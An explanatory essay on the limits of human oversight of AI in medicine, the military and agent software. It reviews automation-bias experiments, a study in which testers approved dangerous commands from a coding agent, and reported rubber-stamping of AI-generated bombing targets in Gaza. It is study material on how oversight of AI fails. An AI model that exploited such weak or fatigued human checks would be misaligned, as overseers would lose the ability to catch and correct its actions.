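# Limits of separating human and machine responsibilities in high-stakes AI use

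## What it means to divide decisions between people and machines

Hospitals, armies, police forces and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to work through more cases than their staff could handle alone. Commonly, the software searches, scores or recommends, and a person makes the decision or can at least reverse it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that policymakers, developers and the organisations that deploy AI have converged on this arrangement as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. How much it protects people from military misuse, mass surveillance, loss of privacy or commercial pressure depends on whether the human check can catch the machine's errors and whether the people in control want what the affected people need.

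*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency department tool that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding. The software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags and the images, then decides what to do for the patient. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, the tendency of a model's performance to decline over time. The tool is a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks, flags or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person.

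### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary pictures a decision as a loop that runs from information to action. With a human in the loop, the machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can step in. Much of this language comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes what each position means in practice. Operators in the loop authorise the release of force, sometimes by choosing from a list of targets. Operators on the loop may have only a short time to veto an attack. When operators are out of the loop, which Bode calls "off the loop", the system finds, tracks and attacks a target without them.

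Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a person "in" the loop differs in kind, not just in degree, from having a person "on" the loop. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If that person is absent or overworked, the process stops in the first design but lets everything through in the second. For example, if the radiologist has to sign every report and goes home, no reports go out. If the hospital instead let the software issue reports unless the radiologist objected within a minute, reports would keep going out after the radiologist had left.

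A person can have different roles in different decisions made with the same machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that prompts the driver to confirm each lane change, picks a route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react.

Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee a check, though. Someone who must click "approve" for every case, and does so without looking, is in the loop but oversees nothing. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving machine output without a check that could change the result. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who checks perfunctorily.

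The loop terms also describe little of what happened before the decision reached anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. In the emergency department, the scanner gathers information, the software does part of the analysis, and the doctors choose and act. But a hurried doctor who looks mainly at the highlighted regions is choosing from what the software picked out, and may overlook a bleed that it missed. Bode similarly complains that, with weapons, focusing on the person at the end draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing data.

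### Control of the system as a whole

Overall control is the power to set a system's purpose and limits, to overrule it and to switch it off. A radiologist who can overrule one reading has only a little of this power, while the hospital's managers, who chose the tool and can get rid of it, have more. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The same software may give a board of directors firm control and give its staff, or the public, hardly any, so a claim that humans remain in control is incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

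Some of the most consequential control is upstream control, which people exercise before the machine runs by setting its rules, thresholds and limits. For instance, somebody decides how high the probability of haemorrhage must be before the tool flags a scan, and that choice affects how many bleeds go unflagged on every later shift. Baum and Laux call this control anticipatory. A person can set an emergency braking system's sensitivity in advance, even though no driver can intervene while it brakes. Baum and Laux add the condition that people must be able to inspect how the system then behaves and revise the limits; otherwise the setting is just part of the design.

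Upstream control, in which people set limits beforehand, is appealing for AI agents because they carry out many-step tasks by themselves, too quickly for anyone to review each step. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that this kind of oversight will become more common for that reason. Its weakness is that the people who write the limits have to foresee the situations those limits must cover. Agents are meant to be flexible, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. These researchers also want people to supervise agents while they run, which brings back the problem of speed.

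"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the weapons debate for control that goes beyond a person's nominal presence. According to Bode, it at first concerned mainly the last step, the use of force. Later writers extended it to the whole life of a system, from research and testing to use and retirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's philosophical version, which Baum and Laux recommend as a complement to their own scheme, has two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons ("tracking"), and the outcome must be traceable to a person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it ("tracing"). Neither version sets a numerical threshold for sufficient control.

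### Why people favour the division, and Bainbridge's objection

There are good reasons to divide the work. Machines are fast and can apply the same criteria across thousands of files. People can weigh ethical considerations and social norms, may judge unusual cases better, and can be held responsible for the result. Armed forces also have practical reasons. Bode notes that they collect more data than their personnel can review and that many struggle to recruit. A British defence document makes it a guiding principle to give people and machines the tasks that each does best.

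There is some evidence that a well-designed division works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the machine offers a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability fixed in advance. The machine decides if the set holds a single answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. Restricting the person's choices in this way made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, though they describe the overall research as mixed.

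The classic objection predates all of these systems. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) gave the first clear statement that automating routine work leaves people the part they are worst placed to do. Designers automate whatever they can, and the operator gets what is left, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use. An operator who has watched for months may handle the controls like a beginner, and will have to take over just when the process is going wrong and requires more skill than usual. Knowledge of the current situation fades as well. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

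Watching is no easier for people. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A harder problem is that the operator must check whether the computer is doing its job well, even though it was installed because it does that job better than the operator. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", and reports that several writers consider it "no longer sufficient" to give people and machines the work each does best. That approach treats their strengths as fixed, but dividing the work this way weakens the human ones.

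Bainbridge recommended that operators practise regularly, by hand or on a simulator, and have better displays and alarms. Bainbridge also warned that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. The objection applies less to a radiologist who still reads every scan, and so stays in practice, than to a plant operator who watches a steady dial. Mitchell and colleagues think it also applies to people who supervise AI agents, and they collect early evidence of fading skills and of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.

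### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions of effective oversight beyond a person's presence: power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, the self-control to act on them, and intentions that fit the role. Each can fail while the others hold. A worker beside a factory robot lacks power if the stop button is broken. An operator with a few seconds to respond to a warning may have a working button but no way to find out whether to press it. Someone watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may lack self-control if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software may have power, information and full concentration, but use them to overwrite the high rankings of applicants of colour. All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a given job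 requires.

They also observe that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If the hospital gives the radiologist ten seconds per scan, the radiologist's name is still on the report, but one of the grounds for blame is gone. Gaube and colleagues describe this as giving people the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. It can create a responsibility gap, where a machine contributed to harm and no person can fairly be held to account.

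People seem to notice when they have no meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, not how responsible they are, but it matters for safeguards that rely on their sense of duty.

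The gap may be narrower than it first looks. On Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can be responsible at once, so a manager who knew the stop button was broken and could have had it repaired is answerable even if the worker is not. A true gap exists only if no one in the chain had all three of power, knowledge and self-control. That seems more likely when many people and firms each contribute a small piece.

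### How many errors get through

Simple arithmetic shows what the human check is worth. Let N be the number of recommendations a system makes, e the share that are wrong, and d the share of the wrong ones that people catch. The number of errors that reach the world is then

N × e × (1 − d)

If a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, then 4 of the 20 errors get through. Suppose the institution then sends the same reviewers 10,000 recommendations. The machine's error rate is still 2%, which makes 200 errors, but the reviewers are rushed and catch only 40% of them. Now 120 errors get through, thirty times as many as before, though the volume has only grown tenfold.

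These figures are invented, but d can be measured, and it can be very low. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the tool and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, so d fell as N rose, as in the second calculation. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

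Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in numbers that supported that decision. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk in the test environment, and developers with something to lose might look more carefully. Even so, these factors are unlikely to fully explain such a low result.

Anthropic also found that ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users approve without looking. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent sometimes presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they suggest that people look harder at a few large questions than at many small ones. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reports Anthropic's finding that new users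 let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience, choosing to move from approving each step ("in the loop") to supervising the agent as it works ("on the loop").

The formula gives trivial and fatal mistakes equal weight and omits the errors people add when they overrule a machine that was right. It also treats d as a single number, although d depends on workload, training and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary).

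### Harm without error

The formula's largest omission is intended-use harm, which comes from a system that works as the people controlling it wish. The formula covers only error harm, meaning harm from a machine mistake that nobody wanted and no check caught. Suppose a government uses a camera network to identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration so that it can punish them. If the network identifies everyone correctly, e is zero and the formula gives zero, even if the demonstrators are punished. A more accurate machine or a more attentive reviewer would make matters worse for them.

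Of the four conditions, only fitting intentions addresses this problem, and only in part. Sterz and colleagues ask that an overseer intend to reduce risks and give suitable weight to the interests of users and others. But the institution writes the job description and picks the overseer. A conscientious official who checks that each name on the government's list matches the right face is doing the job as defined. Protecting the demonstrators would take someone who can refuse the purpose itself, such as a court, a legislature, or a supplier who will not sell the system.

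Some cases fall between the two kinds of harm. A company may know that its software wrongly turns customers away, yet employ too few reviewers to catch the mistakes because each refusal saves money. The software makes the individual mistakes, but management decides to let them stand.

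## Experiments on people checking machine advice

To measure d, the share of a machine's errors that people catch, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. They usually give participants these cases with advice attached and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. Automation bias appears as errors of commission, when people act on a wrong recommendation, or errors of omission, when they overlook something because the machine raised no alarm. People can also reject advice that was right, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

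### How often people follow wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether a partly obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

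When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials and members of the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, practice scores and trust in AI. If participants had caught the error in all the other trials, d would be about 92% for the cadets and 82% for the public. It is probably lower, because the analysis seems to include trials where participants had already made the AI's mistake themselves, so the error went through without a switch. The number of trials in the analysis roughly matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, which would include those trials.

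The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can't identify the aircraft themselves can't check a machine's identification. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI explain part of the cadets' advantage, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Consistent with their view, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

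In both groups, participants failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because people who already had the right answer had no reason to switch. But rejecting good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it and shot the aircraft down.

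Doctors have done much worse than the cadets in some experiments. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. In one of the 11 healthcare studies, 30 physicians interpreted heart tracings, sometimes with an automated diagnosis. Wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows, and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

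A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a similar drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment and treats it as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. So d was about 0.2 for the inexperienced radiologists, who let through four of every five errors, and below 0.5 for the very experienced ones.

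Later work suggests that experience may protect people more against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each group gave only 30 such ratings per condition, so this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to false alarms.

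Experience seems to help less when the machine misses something. Romeo and Conti report that in the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists accepted more falsely high ratings than their colleagues, but all groups made similar numbers of omission errors. Another set of experiments in the review found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI missed than rejecting a false alarm. With a false alarm, the person checking knows where to look. A hospital that measured d only on false alarms would therefore probably overestimate how well its doctors protect patients.

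### When the checker has a preference

In three of the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, participants tended to accept the machine's advice when it fitted what they already believed, and showed no general tendency to defer to it. In one of these studies, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts, and were more willing to follow a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. A reviewer like this may catch many errors, but the corrections will tend to help the people the reviewer already favours.

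The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice from a machine. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), it recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

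Some professionals decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but were still biased by nationality. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human checking thus failed to remove a bias that the researchers had pointed out in advance.

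Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants picked that person only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion. But a small, consistent influence is enough to change who gets hired when it is repeated over many decisions. The researchers also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The evidence for this is weaker because, in their own analysis, personal preferences affected choices about equally with either AI or with none.

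In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. The experiment paid participants to pick good performers, and the generic model predicted performance somewhat better in the data used to build it, so an overseer loyal to the company had a reason to follow it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes and clearer rules on when to override the AI, so that fairness does not depend on each reviewer.

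A machine can also make it easier for people to do what they know is wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people report die rolls for money, either themselves or through a machine. People cheated more when they delegated the reporting, especially when they could give the machine a vague goal, such as earning more, without telling it to lie. In such cases, the harm comes from the person in control, so asking that person to supervise the machine more closely would not help.

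Feeling responsible is also a weak safeguard. In *Don't blame me*, 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A decision aid disabled options it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or only one. Participants felt less responsible only when they had a single option, and with two they felt about as responsible as with six. In the last emergency, every option led to a crash by design, so participants with several options accepted responsibility for a crash they could not have prevented.

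The decision aid also improved accuracy only when it left the person a single option, and therefore no choice. The drone study's participants were not professional overseers and nothing real was at stake, but the study suggests that a designer could abuse the division of labour by leaving a worker two options, one of them useless. The worker might still feel in charge.

### Radiologists who overrule the machine

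Some evidence from hospitals looks much more favorable to human oversight. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, uses as its main example a hospital study of more than 32,000 scans. Radiologists disagreed with an AI tool on about one scan in fifty and were right in almost 90% of those disagreements.

*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) summarises a paper in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* by researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital group. Over 18 months, radiologists read 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs, and software from the company Aidoc checked the same scans. The radiologists and the software agreed in 97.8% of cases. Specialists then reviewed every disagreement, roughly 715 scans, and sided with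 the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The radiologists were right in 85.6% of the cases where they rejected the software's alarm and in 89.8% of the cases where they reported a clot that the software had not flagged. The software missed 15% of the confirmed clots, so the radiologists prevented a lot of harm.

But these figures don't give d. If the software and the radiologist both missed a clot, they agreed, so the specialists had no disagreement to review. The study therefore counted the errors that people caught but not all those they missed. Any wrong advice that radiologists accepted would be among the 97.8%. The share of disagreements in which the AI was right is also somewhat uncertain. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, which covered an earlier presentation of the same 32,501 scans, reported 23%, about twice the published figure.

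At another hospital, the machine might read scans better than the radiologists. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients scanned between 2018 and 2020. Of 717 patients with a clot, the AI missed 23 and the radiologists missed 60. Here too, the researchers rechecked only the cases where the two disagreed, so any clots that both missed were not counted.

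*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled the results of many experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a problem for the usual argument for human oversight, since institutions often buy a machine because it outperforms their staff. A person can still improve the results by catching unusual errors, but only if they overrule the machine in the right cases.

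Agreement also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism as a large US health system introduced an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking as carefully. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but they are an imprecise measure of missed clots.

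When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, patients' later scans don't establish which was right. Of the second scans done within 30 days, 54% showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. Treatment could have dissolved the clots, or they may never have been there. Only 3.8% of patients had such a scan, and they were probably not typical.

A radiologist's rate of agreement with an AI tool does not show how carefully they work. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts, a rough sign of attention. The radiologists who did this least and those who did it most both agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings, while those in between agreed with 91%. A hospital that treated disagreement as proof of careful checking would give the same score to a radiologist who ignored the tool and one who examined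 every alert.

### What has worked against over-reliance

Having people judge before they see the advice is one of the better-supported ways to reduce overreliance on it. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients with an AI's help. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked and trusted them less because they took more effort. In two further studies, people assessed a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong. The cadets always answered first, which may partly explain why they resisted bad advice so well.

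Having people judge before they see the machine's advice can also lower accuracy. In a study of doctors reading heart tracings and MRI scans, showing the AI's advice first improved accuracy, although it did more harm when the advice was wrong. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes. If the machine is rarely wrong, judging first could therefore catch more of its errors but still produce more errors overall. Judging first seems most worthwhile when the machine's errors are common or much more harmful than the ones people make alone.

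Explanations of AI advice have mostly been less helpful than hoped. When 92 radiologists read mammograms, maps that highlighted suspicious areas helped if the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis if it was wrong. Clinicians screening chemotherapy prescriptions were no better at spotting errors when they were offered several kinds of explanation, and complicated explanations increased the mental load on people selecting staff. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could even see how the AI had graded each applicant's gender and nationality.

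A possible reason is that people take an explanation as a sign that the machine is reliable, and check less. In an experiment with 731 people and a set of mazes, however, explanations could reduce over-reliance, mainly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. So making a machine's answer quicker to check may matter more than simply giving reasons for it.

The effect of training appears to depend on what people learn. Romeo and Conti find that expertise in the task itself is the most consistent protection. Among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds, for example, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice. General knowledge of AI helps less consistently. In a study of 9,000 people, from which Kahn and colleagues took their public sample, those who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most were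 better calibrated. An introductory course on AI could conceivably raise staff's confidence more than their skill.

Warning people about an AI's specific weaknesses may be more useful than reminding them that they are responsible. In an experiment with 93 people who chose job candidates, participants checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly if they knew it could make mistakes. Stressing that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect, so requiring reviewers to sign off may not make them more careful.

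Giving reviewers fewer cases is an obvious remedy, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. In an experiment with 40 people, those with less time for the final decision relied more on the AI, while those who had longer to study the problem before seeing its advice trusted their own judgement more. A small study that recorded brain activity also linked heavier mental workload to over-reliance. Both results are consistent with the Anthropic study, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. In the pulmonary embolism study, monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, but so much else changed over those years that the effect of workload on checking remains unclear.

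### From the laboratory to work under time pressure

The machines in these experiments make errors far more often than most machines used at work. The machine was wrong in 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and about half the time in the aircraft experiment. People who see that many mistakes have good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In this respect, experiments may make human checks look better than they are, because people who review an accurate machine get little practice at catching its errors.

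Other differences, by contrast, could make professionals check advice better than participants in experiments do. Participants in a short experiment have no patient or colleague to answer to, and they usually cannot ask for more information, as professionals often can. But high stakes do not necessarily make people check properly. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk is not a significant factor in automation bias, and in one experiment with 40 participants, those in a high-risk condition trusted an unreliable warning system more.

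The effect of time pressure is harder to judge. The radiologists worked for years with real patients, which makes their results more relevant to hospitals than those of any simulation. But in the system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, diagnosis came an average of 3.6 hours after a doctor ordered the scan, so the results are weak evidence about someone who has seconds to approve a target. The cadets had only seconds, but half of them finished the whole survey within 12 minutes, so their results don't show how an officer would perform late in a long shift.

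The cadets could also check the advice against what they saw. For the main results, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to show whether the AI was right. They excluded the harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was completely hidden and participants could not verify the recommendation. An officer who receives a name or a set of coordinates without the underlying intelligence is in much the same position as participants in the harder rounds. Without that intelligence, better training or a few more seconds would do little to help the officer.

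## Target selection in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers who chose bombing targets in Gaza in late 2023 sometimes relied on little more than a name on a computer-generated list. On 7 October that year, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel responded with an unusually intense bombing campaign. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, described how software supplied many of the targets. It draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to kill.

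The officers described three systems. Lavender rated people, The Gospel marked buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracked listed people and alerted officers when they went home. Formally, a person remained part of the decision process. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classifies Lavender as a decision-support system and reports Israel's position that a human operator must approve every lethal action.

### From data to strike

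Target selection began with surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In an interview titled *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak (2026) list phone locations, video footage, payments and family ties among the data Israel holds.

According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender used these data to learn which characteristics known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, had in common. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model has a few confirmed cases and a large unclassified population. The score therefore measures resemblance to the confirmed cases. Police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives can have communication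 patterns similar to those of militants, and the sources said Lavender sometimes flagged them.

The choice of training examples made this worse. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team also trained Lavender on employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests other features for such a machine, including frequent changes of phone or address. The book does not name Lavender, but if Lavender used these features, they would have become less informative once bombing forced civilians to move and share phones.

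Someone has to choose a threshold to turn scores into a list of targets. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names. B., a senior officer, told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were shouting for more. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to list civil defence workers and police.

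The next step was human approval. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm from the voice on the phone that the target was a man, since the groups' armed wings had no women. This check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind. So d, the share of errors that people catch, was close to zero for men whom the system had wrongly listed.

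Once officers had approved a name, they could add it to Where's Daddy? and wait for the target to come home. The army usually struck at night, when the whole family was home, and three sources said it used only unguided bombs on junior militants to save more expensive ones. It also set in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. One source put the limit at 20 for each junior militant and another at 15, and on several occasions the army accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. Sometimes the bomb hit the house after the target had left, because nobody had checked again that he was still there.

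### The military's denial and later investigations

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh each strike's expected civilian harm against its military advantage. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

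The statement mostly describes the rules, while the six officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. The statement's denial that prediction is used is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, though the passages the magazine quotes do not name Lavender.

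The most extensive later investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., *New York Times*, 2024), supports parts of both accounts. It draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and a review of dozens of military records. Sixteen interviewees described databases, including one code-named Lavender, that held the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. This is closer to the military's description than to a machine that scores the whole population. But three officers said that some units treated a person's presence in Lavender as sufficient confirmation. Other officers confirmed a target only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

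Rubber-stamping therefore seems to have happened in some cases but not all, and it is unclear how long it lasted. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for at most two weeks at the start of the war. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks. These statements are difficult to reconcile, and they leave open how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked because of the list.

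The evidence on civilian deaths is stronger. Kingsley and colleagues found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters. They verified the orders with officers familiar with them. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the attack but maintained that it had followed the law. Kingsley and colleagues report that officers could previously risk up to five civilians in some cases, and rarely ten or more. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, gave a lower figure in an article that the NZ Herald carried, putting the 2014 limit at one civilian for a high-level target.

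*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the software, which outsiders still cannot inspect. It added that the evidence suggested the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Woodcock and Rehak argue that Lavender's use systematically violates international humanitarian law, but they draw partly on the same journalism.

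The documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, premiered in September 2026 and features 24 Israeli intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's review. Its directors describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional (Abraham and Szor, 2026, *‘NAZA’*). The film adds testimony to the 2024 investigation but is not an independent check on it, because Abraham also wrote that investigation.

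### What a longer check would have cost

The reported figures imply that Lavender wrongly listed about

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people

Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours of work. Checking each one for 20 minutes would take about 12,333 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in under 13 days. Kingsley and colleagues report that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. They had other work, and the list kept changing, but longer checks would probably have slowed the campaign without making it impossible. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended the short check by saying that a junior militant was not worth the time.

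The estimate of 3,700 assumes that the error rate in the sample held for the whole list. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone would give a plausible range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate. The sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, a looser standard than being a lawful target, so the number of people whom the army had no right to attack could be higher. The figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list.

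The staffing figures assume that reviewers check each name once and that 20 minutes is long enough to find an error. Whether 20 minutes is enough would depend on what the reviewers could see. They might discover that a phone had changed hands if they had the intercepted calls and the reasons for the score, but they could learn nothing in that time if they had only the name and the score.

### Whether control in advance is enough

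A defender of such systems could reply that human control lies in earlier decisions rather than in the last 20 seconds. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control even a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, if they set its targets and limits beforehand. Wood gives the example of someone who sets an office thermostat in the morning and so controls the temperature all day, even if they can't touch the dial again. Wood calls machines that carry out their users' purposes in this way "will-extending", and contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems. The argument concerns autonomous weapons, but it should apply even more easily to Lavender, since a person still approved each target.

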